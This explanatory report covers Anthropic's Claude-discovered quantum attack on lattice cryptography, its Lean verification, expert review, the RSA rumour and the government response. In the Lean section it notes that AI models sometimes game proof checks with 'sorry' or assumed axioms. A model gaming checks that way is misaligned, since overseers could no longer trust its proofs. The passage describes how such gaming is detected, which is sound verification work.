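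Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. CIRG, however, thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, though it leaves open whether they will reduce the resources needed to break practical systems. Aaronson likewise noted before publication that constants "can be and very often are improved." Anthropic's failure to extend the method is evidence that it is hard to extend, but other researchers have only just started to study it.

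An extension that worked at real sizes would matter a great deal, because ML-KEM is already in wide use. Ryan says that most web servers and browsers use it, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage, and OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. ML-DSA and FN-DSA are less common so far, because the risk to stored messages made replacing key exchange more urgent. Aaronson adds that systems based on Module-LWE are apparently not used alone at present, so an attacker would have to break a second system as well.

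Reuters, as quoted by Tsai, reports that the algorithm lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use structured lattices. Otto describes the change as slight and notes that Anthropic still calls them two of "the strongest public key algorithms available." The findings increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

A small reduction in confidence in the standards seems sensible after a galactic attack. The standards are no easier to break now, but one reason to expect them to stay hard to break is weaker. Ryan still considers their foundations solid, but describes the result as a new line of attack that researchers will have to explore.

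### What is known about Claude's part

The public accounts agree that Claude found the attack. Otto reports that Anthropic produced the research with unreleased Claude models, as part of an effort to test what its AI systems can do. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said an internal research Claude model found the quantum method. The two descriptions are compatible, since Otto's covers all four papers and Naru News' covers only the attack.

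Nadim Kobeissi, an outsider who created the encrypted chat application Cryptocat, obtained a copy of the result before Anthropic published it. He wrote in a post that it "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude," with the qualifier "from what I can see" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*).

Kobeissi was describing what he could tell from the copy, and he does not claim to have seen the work being done. His phrase would fit a single request that Claude answered by itself, but it would fit the AES project equally well, where a researcher repeatedly had to keep Claude on the target. His remark is therefore some evidence that Claude supplied the mathematics, but very little evidence about who directed the search.

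Neither CIRG's assessment nor Otto's report gives any of the following details:

- who chose the problem, and whether the request was for an attack on the standards or for something broader
- what prompts people wrote, and how often they intervened
- whether anyone at Anthropic contributed a mathematical idea
- how many agents took part, how long they worked and what the work cost
- which approaches failed before the successful one, and how much effort went into the searches that found nothing

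For HAWK and AES, Anthropic published the approximate cost of each project and an account of what its researchers told Claude. Without similar information for the lattice work, nobody outside the company can say whether the quantum algorithm took more computation to find than the attack on HAWK, or whether Claude needed less help.

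## How the results were checked and written up

Cryptographers had good reason to doubt any announcement of a fast quantum attack on lattices, because human researchers had announced three since April 2024 and experts had found serious flaws in all of them. Anthropic released its results with proofs checked in Lean. The checked proofs establish that the formal theorems are true, but people still have to compare those theorems with the papers. Some members of CIRG had two weeks with the results before publication, and CIRG estimated the resources the attack would need against real systems.

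### Three claims by human researchers

In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024), Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced a much stronger result than Claude's. The paper described a quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE that ran in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. Earlier proofs by Regev and others connect LWE to lattices in general, so the algorithm would also have found fairly short vectors in every lattice, structured or not. Until then, nobody had found even a subexponential algorithm for that problem.

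Chen pointed out that the algorithm did not break Kyber, as ML-KEM was then called. With errors as small as Kyber's, the algorithm needed a modulus that grew at least roughly as the square of the number of unknowns. For 768 unknowns that square is 589,824, while Kyber's modulus is 3,329. Chen left further improvement to future work, but the algorithm turned out to be wrong. The quantum complexity theorist Thomas Vidick was among those who found the flaw, and Chen withdrew the claim within days, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), an article on PostQuantum.com.

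In May 2026 Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University claimed to break the standards themselves. The last of Luo's four papers, posted on 17 May, described attacks on ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and the NTRU encryption schemes at all their standard sizes. The attacks supposedly needed a quantum computer with only about 1,400 logical qubits (error-corrected quantum counterparts of bits).

Ivezic (2026) went through the series with Jasmine Sandler, a cryptographer at Ivezic's consulting firm, in *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*. They noticed that the attack on ML-KEM works on a quantity that depends only on the public table of coefficients. Two keys with the same table and different secrets would give the same output, so the output can't reveal either secret. By 25 May, eight days after Luo's last paper, two other experts had reported fatal flaws. Daniel Apon, a former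 NIST cryptographer now at the defence company Anduril, confirmed that the attack's target does not depend on the secret. Thomas Espitau found that the attack returns the wrong kind of mathematical object, and that Luo had cited one of Espitau's papers for a result about HAWK that the paper does not contain.

Luo's own formulas also require 64 registers of 46,080 qubits each in one stage of the attack, or 2,949,120 qubits, about 2,100 times the advertised total. Luo provided no program that ran the attack on a tiny example, although an ordinary computer could have handled the smallest cases. The abstract of a revised version of *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)* still presents an attack on ML-KEM-1024 that succeeds with at least 99% probability.

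Daniel Simon's claim was harder to dismiss. Simon, who works on cryptography at Amazon Web Services, had discovered an early quantum algorithm that led Peter Shor to the one that breaks RSA. In the summer of 2026 he released a draft with a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem that earlier research had linked to LWE and to short vectors in lattices. He called the draft preliminary, and several of its proofs were only sketches. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* gives the dates of what followed:

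- **6 August:** PostQuantum.com published its first analysis, which identified four places where the proof could fail.
- **9 August:** Apon published a paper that named a theorem Simon's argument needed and did not have. Apon, Daniel Bernstein, Elena Kirshanova and others were checking the draft together on a Discord server, where Simon also took part.
- **10 August:** Apon said that one of Simon's lemmas, or intermediate results, was false and that he saw no way to repair the analysis.
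- **11 August:** Simon posted a revised draft that defended the lemma. Apon replied that night with a one-page counterexample.
- **15 August:** Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published a proof that the algorithm cannot work.

The last step settled more than the earlier ones, because an algorithm might still work even if a false lemma ruins its proof. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry showed that Simon's algorithm discards information it needs, so it either gives wrong answers or takes exponential time, and a better analysis can't fix that. They also released Lean code so that others could check their proof by machine. Ragavan had earlier helped Simon, whose draft cites a private communication from Ragavan. Simon added a note about the refutation in October and revised the paper, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn the refutation.

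These claims failed at different points, and each has a counterpart among the questions to ask about Claude's result.

| Question | Where an earlier claim fell short | What answers it for Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | Simon's proof relied on a false lemma | the Lean proof |
| Is it the theorem that the paper claims? | Luo's attack on ML-KEM computed something unrelated to the secret | people who compare the formal statement with the paper |
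| Does it matter in practice? | Chen's algorithm, even if correct, would not have reached Kyber | CIRG's cost estimate |

### What Lean can establish

Anthropic published the four papers together with a formalization in Lean 4. If Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the definitions, the stated assumptions and the basic axioms. Lean would reject an argument like Simon's at the proof of the false lemma.

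OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, gives some idea of how much this helps. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog that Kevin Buzzard founded, reports that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had a Lean version. Three papers are too few to compare error rates, but Lean catches the kind of sign error that people overlook.

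The post also warns against trusting AI-written Lean code without checking it. Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false theorem, and AI models sometimes satisfy a check without doing what its designers intended. For example, a model can use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement without proof, or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Both tricks are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. An independently written proof checker gives some protection against bugs in Lean. But as of 12 November, nobody had run these tests systematically on many AI-generated proofs, including those in OpenAI's release.

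A Lean theorem can depend on assumptions that don't appear in its list of axioms, because they can be written into the theorem as conditions. For example, Lean can verify, using only standard axioms, that an algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if one of its stages runs in polynomial time. This theorem gives a bound on the algorithm's running time only if someone has also proved that the stage runs in polynomial time. People often include a known result as a condition in this way when nobody has yet translated it into Lean.

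A theorem about a quantum attack involves many such choices. Whoever writes it must define a quantum computer, decide what counts as one step, and specify how often the algorithm may fail. They may also assume that known quantum algorithms work instead of proving it in Lean. A reader therefore has to look at the theorem's conditions and definitions as well as its axioms. CIRG's assessment does not discuss these choices or mention Lean.

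### How a correct proof can miss the point

Suppose a paper describes an algorithm that finds a shortest vector in any lattice. Cryptographers understand this to mean the shortest vector other than zero. In the lattice generated by (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the example from the first section, (−1, 2) is a correct answer. If whoever translates the theorem into Lean forgets to exclude zero, the formal version requires only that the algorithm return a lattice point at least as close to the origin as any other. The origin always meets this requirement, so Lean will accept a proof that a program is correct even if it ignores its input and returns (0, 0).

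Mistakes about running time can be harder to spot. Suppose that the paper gives a running time of at most n^(c log2 n) steps for some constant c. It means that a single value of c works for every n. If the translator reverses the order of these two conditions, the formal statement becomes "for every n, there is some c that works." Now c can change with n, and even a search that takes 2^n steps satisfies the statement:

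| Size n | Steps taken by the search | Value of c that works |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 10.24 |
| 65,536 | 2^65536 | 256 |

The search takes exponential time, and no single c would work for all sizes. The two formal statements differ only in the order of their symbols, but the intended one would be a major result about lattices, while the other is true of almost any algorithm that eventually stops. Both examples are invented, and neither describes a mistake in Anthropic's files.

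Lean can't detect either mistake because it checks the proof against the formal statement, "not against the mathematician's sentence" (*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*). The lecture notes describe this as a serious problem for AI systems that train on formalized problems, since one such project translated 1.64 million statements, too many for anyone to read. But the four papers have only a few main theorems, so a specialist can compare each theorem with its formal version.

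A good match between the main theorems still doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem that Lean checked is still true, but the check gives no assurance about the written proof.

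Bastounis and colleagues also proved that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the translator has to resolve ambiguities in ordinary language. This means no program can do it reliably for every text, but a cryptographer can still compare one theorem with one paper or ask the paper's authors what they meant.

Mathematicians often regard a written proof as a sign that a formal proof exists. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue that the existence of a formal proof isn't enough to justify the written one, and that the formal proof must also represent the written one adequately.

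### Anthropic's list of departures

Anthropic's repository lists where the formal statements depart from the papers. Richard DeMillo is a computer scientist who co-wrote a well-known critique of formal verification in 1979. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he links to this list to support his point that formal correctness "does not establish equivalence to every published claim."

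If the formal theorem is more general than the paper's, the paper's theorem follows from it. If the formal theorem covers only a special case, the remaining cases depend on the written proof and the people who have read it. If the two theorems use different definitions, someone has to show that the definitions agree wherever the theorem applies.

The list makes this work easier because a reader knows where to start. But it can include only the differences that Anthropic noticed, so accidental ones, such as a forgotten condition or a reversed order, are the most likely to be missing. A careful reader would still compare the main statements directly.

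DeMillo gives a historical reason for caution. NASA's SIFT project in the 1980s was a prominent attempt at formal verification, and DeMillo says an independent review found that its results fell short of the publicity. To its credit, Anthropic published a list of departures, which gives reviewers the information they need to look for such gaps.

Claude's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains examples of harmless departures from published work. Asher (2026) found in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* that the final theorem matches the usual statement, but some intermediate results differ from those in the published papers. Some apply only to Frey curves, a special family of curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. Asher had one AI agent compare selected passages from the papers with the Lean code and a second agent challenge its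 report. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error.

A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can differ from the written proof without harm as long as Lean accepts the final statement, which is short and familiar. The lattice theorem is new, so there was no trusted formal statement to compare it with. Its intermediate results also matter more to readers, because cryptographers want to know whether they can improve the attack, and for that they need to understand and reuse its parts. A Lean proof that reached the final theorem in a somewhat different way would confirm the theorem but be less useful for checking those parts.

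### What is known of the human work

Comparing the papers with the formalization requires an understanding of both Lean and lattice cryptography. Anthropic's accounts of the AES and zeta-function results describe who checked those results and how.

Less is known about how the lattice papers were checked and written up. CIRG's assessment refers throughout to "Anthropic's findings" and never mentions Claude, so it doesn't distinguish Claude's work from that of the people who verified the results or wrote them up. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the written argument a human expert at Anthropic had checked independently of Claude.

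The papers are important even with a complete Lean proof, because few people can learn a new method from Lean code. Before the release, Aaronson wrote that the algorithm "*must* represent a significant advance in quantum algorithms in general," but that outsiders would not understand how it worked until Anthropic published the paper. The paper also states that the attack is not practical against ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Someone who read only the Lean theorem would have to work that out from the formula.

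### The expert panel

CIRG reviews advances in cryptanalysis and advises on how to disclose them. Most of its 21 members work at universities, and all of them serve in a personal capacity. Several have spent much of their careers on the problems in Anthropic's papers:

- Chris Peikert, who wrote the 2016 survey of lattice cryptography, also helped develop an earlier quantum attack on some structured lattices.
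- Noah Stephens-Davidowitz co-wrote the 2020 paper on short vectors in module lattices.
- Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.
- Daniele Micciancio and Vinod Vaikuntanathan are leading lattice cryptographers whom Simon had thanked for discussions of his draft.

Among the other panel members, Ryan Williams works on computational complexity, and Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger study the weaknesses of cryptography in use. Someone who helped design a standard has a reason to hope it survives, but also knows it unusually well, and many panel members have no such stake.

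Anthropic shared its results with several of the CIRG panel's members two weeks before publication. In its assessment of 30 November, CIRG does not say that anyone checked the proofs line by line. It calls the quantum algorithm Anthropic's "most prominent claim" and reports the failure to find other attacks as something "Anthropic said." The panel mostly addressed what the result means for the systems people use.

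CIRG's work still provides some evidence that the attack is correct. CIRG tried to reduce the computing resources the attack needs before estimating them, which involves going through the algorithm and asking whether each step is necessary. A specialist who does this has a good chance of noticing a step that doesn't work. Two weeks is also about as long as experts took to find fatal flaws in the earlier claims, although many more people could examine those.

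### How far the attack is from working

The theorem does not tell anyone what the attack would cost against ML-KEM. At n = 256, with the logarithm to base 2, the running time n^(poly(k) log n) becomes 2^(64 × poly(k)). For ML-KEM-512, which has k = 2, different polynomials would give very different results:

| If poly(k) were | Steps at n = 256 and k = 2 |
|---|---|
| k^2 | 2^256 |
| k^3 | 2^512 |
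| k^4 | 2^1024 |

These polynomials are only examples, and the formula also leaves out smaller factors. To find how much computation the algorithm really needs, someone has to count its operations at the sizes in use.

CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need. It concluded that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards.

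2^1000 is about 10^301. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had been a quantum computer performing 10^20 operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed fewer than 10^118 operations. *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, refers to running times "longer than the life of the galaxy," which greatly understates them.

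The use of AI models is a possible weakness in the estimate. A model might overlook a way to save work, and CIRG published neither the calculation nor the names of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation or tell whether Claude was one of the models used. But the margin is so large that ordinary mistakes would not change the conclusion. Even if the models missed a way to cut the work by a factor of 2^100, the attack would still need more than 2^900 operations. The estimate would have to be too high by a factor of more than 2^870 for the attack to come near NIST's 2^128 target for ML-KEM-512.

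This margin applies only to the present algorithm. A new idea could reduce poly(k), and in the table above, going from k^4 to k^2 lowers the exponent by 768. The estimate shows that the attack is useless now, but gives little indication of how hard it would be to improve.

### After publication

The first notable correction was Aaronson's update about the rank, which changed his own post, not the papers. Tsai quoted the update on 3 December, and it mentions no flaw in the proof.

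A few days is little time to check the results, although experts needed only slightly longer to find the flaws in the earlier claims. Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards. The Lean proof makes a failure like Simon's very unlikely, but a mismatch between the formal theorems and the papers could take longer to find because fewer people can read both.

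## 16 to 30 November 2026: from private drafts to publication

Anthropic gave outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks with its lattice results before it published them on 30 November 2026. Meanwhile a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA, an older system that does not use lattices. The rumour reached the press and a German government agency, and may have affected Anthropic's share price. The episode raised the question of how to disclose a mathematical weakness in encryption, which no software update can repair.

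### The private review

Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, later said the review began when Anthropic sent out a package of roughly 26 results from an unreleased model, after about 20 specialists in lattice cryptography had met at MIT. His account comes from Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report. The meeting was probably the "Lattice Frontier" workshop, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) places at MIT in mid-November. Inquisitr, which also uses AI tools to write its stories, reports that cryptographers learned of the finding after the workshop.

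CIRG confirms that "several of us" received the results on 16 November. According to Otto, Anthropic shared drafts with the US government on the same day. Inquisitr mentions the government's copy but gives no date, so the timing depends on Otto's report. If Otto is correct, the government did not receive the results before the cryptographers did.

Drake traces the review to an initiative by Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to coordinate AI companies, NIST and academic cryptographers. CIRG's wording suggests that its members received the drafts as individuals, and the group may not have formally existed yet. The group became publicly known only on the last weekend of November. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found that its website offered advice on disclosure, communication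 with affected parties and planning for encryption failures. The site did not explain how the group chose what to review or whether it had any formal authority.

Anthropic first planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, according to Drake. It moved the release to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then to Monday the 30th. The second delay meant that over the holiday weekend a growing number of people knew something was coming, but almost none of them could read it.

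### How the rumour came to be about RSA

Talk of a secret breakthrough began before the review. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a web page that tracked the evidence, traces it to speculation in October about AI results in mathematics, followed by anonymous posts in November. Some people claimed a proof that P = NP, which would mean that fast solutions exist for many problems that now seem too hard for computers.

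The rumours gained credibility on 25 November, when the respected computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to cryptanalysis. He trusted his sources but had not seen the work. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes how Elon Musk and others amplified the story until it became a rumour about factoring, the problem behind RSA. A "bombshell" in cryptanalysis could concern any system, but RSA is the one most people have heard of.

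Recent events made the rumour easier to believe. Claude had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, and RSA keys are made from primes. In September an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. Google DeepMind had reported that AI agents under human supervision found two weaknesses in systems that use 1,024-bit RSA keys. But in the September factoring Claude coordinated computing capacity and did not find a new algorithm. The rumour concerned RSA-2048 keys, which contain a 617-digit number, and the work of factoring a number with known methods rises steeply with its length.

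Press coverage began on Saturday 28 November, when the Guardian described rumours of significant findings at leading AI companies and noted that no company had confirmed them.

That weekend Steve Weis, the Anthropic employee who co-wrote the HAWK paper, shared a link to a page on CIRG's website for a statement the group had not yet published. Readers found a list of 21 eminent cryptographers, a group name containing the word "incident" and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Anyone who had heard the rumour could take this as a sign that the experts were preparing to announce a disaster. ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, lists the empty page among the things that fuelled the speculation.

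On Sunday Weis wrote that CIRG "is an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group," and that nobody should read his post as an announcement. He was right that the group was independent, but he did not clarify what the statement was about. Anthropic did not answer Otto's questions about the group or the rumours. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions vague social media posts by employees, and researchers who said they had seen the findings.

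The posts grew more alarming as the weekend went on. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, quotes one from 29 November about a fast method of factoring. The poster warned that anyone could pose as a certificate authority, one of the organizations whose signatures let a browser confirm a website is genuine. Such a method would allow this, but the poster had no evidence that one existed. Musk said he was hearing the rumour "from a few people."

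On Monday morning Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said that its experts were "intensively reviewing claims" that someone had broken RSA-2048. Tangermann (2026) reports this in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, under a longer headline in which the agency warns that RSA "may have been cracked." In the quoted statement, the agency said only that it was checking. By then officials were looking into the rumour because of the publicity, and their interest was taken as evidence for it and became a further reason to publicize it.

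Another announcement that morning added to the confusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, found no indication of a link between the delay and the cryptography rumours.

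Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq earlier that month, so the rumours also mattered to investors. The shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, and Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) attributes the jump to the encryption rumours. The delay in training was also news that day, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the rumours caused. Investors were trading without access to the papers. Constantin still described the result as unpublished at 4:53 p.m. New York time, nearly an hour after the exchange closed.

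### The denials

Several people and organizations contradicted the RSA story before Anthropic published anything. Otto reported Coinbase's statement, and Constantin collected the three from 30 November.

| Date | Who | Basis | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | Scott Aaronson | specific information, but had not seen the work | no "imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems" |
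| 28 November | Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | public information | no specific, actionable sign of an immediate practical threat |
| 30 November | Nadim Kobeissi | a copy of the result | it "does not concern RSA" |
| 30 November | Yael Tauman Kalai, MIT | member of CIRG | it will not threaten today's encryption |
| 30 November | an unnamed US government source | not stated, but the government had drafts | the work is theoretical |

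The statements from people close to the work came last. Aaronson's was the earliest and turned out to be accurate, but it covered only the one breakthrough he had specific information about. Readers who believed the companies had several breakthroughs could accept his reassurance and still worry about RSA. Coinbase could say only that it had seen no evidence, which is weaker than a denial from someone who has read the paper.

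Kobeissi's post was the most useful to the public because it separated the actual result from the rumour in one sentence, without revealing how the attack worked. He told readers that the result was real, that he considered it very significant and that it had nothing to do with RSA. He refused to share more before Anthropic published because he did not want to be rude to the authors.

### What Anthropic released on 30 November

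Anthropic published the four papers and their Lean versions on Monday evening. It wrote on X that the work had no practical effect on the security systems in use today, ABC News reports. CIRG published its assessment the same day and agreed. Anthropic also warned that its findings could lead to more destructive breakthroughs, according to a Politico report quoted by Inquisitr.

The company said it works on cryptography to evaluate what its models can do and to help make encryption harder to attack. Otto reports that the company published the papers so that outside researchers could check them. Researchers could not have checked the proofs from a summary.

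The four papers may contain most of the package, even though Drake's account mentions about 26 results. One paper can contain many results, and CIRG links to the public repository as the collection its members received on 16 November. It is unclear from Drake's account, as Basis Desk reports it, whether Anthropic held back any of the results.

The immediate reaction was relief. Pearl called the news a "nothingburger" in a good way, but also called the findings remarkable for cryptographers. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more." Another researcher who had reviewed the work told NPR that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise." Inquisitr quotes both remarks to NPR.

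### Why a theorem is harder to disclose than a bug

A researcher who finds a bug in a program usually tells the program's maker, waits for a fix, and publishes the details once users have had time to install it. This is called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic could do something similar with HAWK because the scheme was still a candidate and its designers could withdraw it.

A practical attack on ML-KEM would be much harder to handle. The weakness would lie in the mathematical problem itself, so every correct implementation would share it, and no company could remove it by correcting its own code. Users would need a different system. NIST took eight years to go from its call for candidates to the finished standard, and organizations then need more time to install a new system everywhere. Even well-resourced companies like Anthropic and OpenAI had scheduled their move to post-quantum cryptography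 for several years in the future. A new system also would not protect messages encrypted under the old one that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

Defenders can still prepare for such a failure. CIRG recommends using the highest security level that each application can support. It also encourages designs that let an operator replace one scheme quickly, and hybrids, which combine systems based on different kinds of mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. NIST has already chosen HQC, a backup that does not depend on lattices. CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardize more alternatives, even if they are somewhat less efficient. These measures take time and money, so they are most useful if people adopt them before anyone finds a working attack.

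The other difficulty is that it is usually impossible to show that a mathematical attack works without revealing it. A software company can tell its customers to install an update without explaining how to exploit the bug. Someone with a practical attack on encryption could also prove it while keeping the method secret, for example by forging a signature for a key that a sceptic has chosen. But nobody can run an attack that needs more than 2^1000 operations, so the only convincing evidence is the proof, and anyone who can follow the proof learns the method.

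Cryptographers have a partial solution to this problem. A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that someone has a valid proof without revealing it. In principle, Anthropic could have used one to establish that its theorem was true. But the method would have remained hidden, so outside experts could not have estimated the computing resources the attack needs at the sizes used in practice or tried to improve it, which is what users of ML-KEM most needed them to do.

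### Publish, review or withhold

Yilei Chen, Ming-Xing Luo and Daniel Simon made their claims of quantum attacks on lattices public before the claims were confirmed. This warns everyone at the same time and lets any expert look for mistakes, including people no organizer would have thought to invite. Experts found fatal flaws in all three claims within about two weeks. But the public also hears about a possible catastrophe before anyone knows whether it is real. An AI company that can produce many such claims could cause many false alarms.

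CIRG supports a period of private review. In its assessment, it welcomes research of this kind by AI companies "with responsible disclosure of the results." The review let Anthropic's papers appear together with an independent judgement of their practical importance, which Chen's and Luo's papers lacked. Drake considers the review a net positive, but thinks there were too many reviewers and that they should have used an encrypted messenger such as Signal instead of the workplace chat service Slack. He attributes the leaks to carelessness rather than bad intentions. The organizers plan a successor to CIRG, ideally as an independent non-profit.

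Showing the drafts to fewer reviewers would make a leak less likely, but it would raise the chance of missing an error or a possible improvement. It would also limit advance knowledge to fewer people, which matters more when the company that made the discovery is publicly traded.

The case for withholding an attack is strongest when the attack might work against systems that people can't replace quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI reported other weaknesses, in cryptography now in use, to the US government without publishing the details. They say they consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when. They also point out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research, which limits how long secrecy can help. If someone else finds the same weakness, users who received no warning are worse off.

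Withholding the lattice attack would have achieved little. No attacker can use it as it stands, and people who are now choosing post-quantum systems can take it into account before they commit. Publication carries some risk, because the proof gives everyone a starting point for a better attack, and CIRG expects improvements. But cryptographers would need the same proof to find out how far those improvements can go. For a result this far from practical use, a short private review followed by full publication seems the best of the three options.

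### Whether secrecy caused the panic

An obvious criticism of the private review is that it caused the alarm it should have prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI had still not commented on the rumours by Monday, the delays extended the wait over a weekend, and an Anthropic employee drew attention to an empty page. People assumed the worst because they had no official account of the real result.

The timing supports only part of this charge. According to America 2.0, the rumours began in October, weeks before Anthropic shared its drafts, so the review can't have started them. The story also kept growing for three days after Aaronson's reassurance on Friday, and some people would probably have kept believing it whatever Anthropic said. But the leaks from the review and the signs that experts were preparing a statement made an existing rumour much more credible.

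Defenders of the review can reply that experts needed the time. Drake says the estimated number of operations needed for the attack fell from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000 in the run-up to publication. The second figure can only be rough, since CIRG puts the true number far above 2^1,000. Still, a reduction by a factor of around 2^9,000 in two weeks shows how unreliable a first estimate can be. The attack remained just as impractical, but nobody could have been sure of that on 16 November. If the estimate had fallen to 2^100, the advice to users of ML-KEM would have been very different.

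This justifies holding back the papers and the verdict until the experts had finished, but not staying silent about the subject. The reviewers knew from the first day that the results concerned lattices, and Anthropic could have confirmed this on Saturday without revealing the method or prejudging how much computation the attack would need. Even a sentence like Kobeissi's, which ruled out RSA without naming lattices, would have helped.

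Such a statement could truthfully have said that the forthcoming papers did not concern RSA, but reporters would then have asked whether Anthropic had found anything else. That question would have been awkward, since Aaronson had written of one or more bombshells at two companies, and both did have unpublished findings about cryptography in use.

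## December 2026: the findings that were withheld, and the official response

Two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had privately told it about weaknesses in cryptography now in use. These weaknesses are separate from Claude's lattice attack. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and did not publish them. The remedy is to move to NIST's post-quantum standards, but the lattice attack concerns two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anyone who confused the two findings might therefore have put off the move the government was asking for.

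### The warning of 2 December

The NSA (2026) urged the people who own, run or supply national security systems (the US government's classified and military networks) to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its announcement cited the companies' discoveries, the existing concern about quantum computers, and adversaries who already collect encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later.

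The agency asked these organizations to list the cryptography each system depends on, assess the risk, and decide what to replace first. It was particularly concerned about firmware, the software built into a device, and the hardware that checks whether firmware is genuine. The algorithms in these parts can be hard or impossible to change after purchase, so a device bought now with an older signature scheme may need replacing before the end of its working life. The NSA wants buyers' contracts to require the post-quantum algorithms on its approved list, CNSA 2.0. A CNSA 2.0 deadline was less than a month away, on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

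On the same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. This wording leaves open a threat that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but some way off.

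*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order in June had already given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must switch to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031.

That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the government's advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

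None of these announcements identified the affected systems. The NSA's accompanying guidance, which some readers searched for clues, tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods. This list is weak evidence about the discoveries because, as Matishak and Martin point out, those methods were not approved for national security systems anyway, and the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened them.

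### How officials separated the two findings

On 2 December it was unclear whether the government was referring to Claude's lattice attack. Matishak and Martin noticed two signs that it was not. The NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural, and it still recommended the lattice standards. Other reporters did connect the two, including Chowdhary (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Anthropic's disclosure of the lattice results had contributed to the government's warning.

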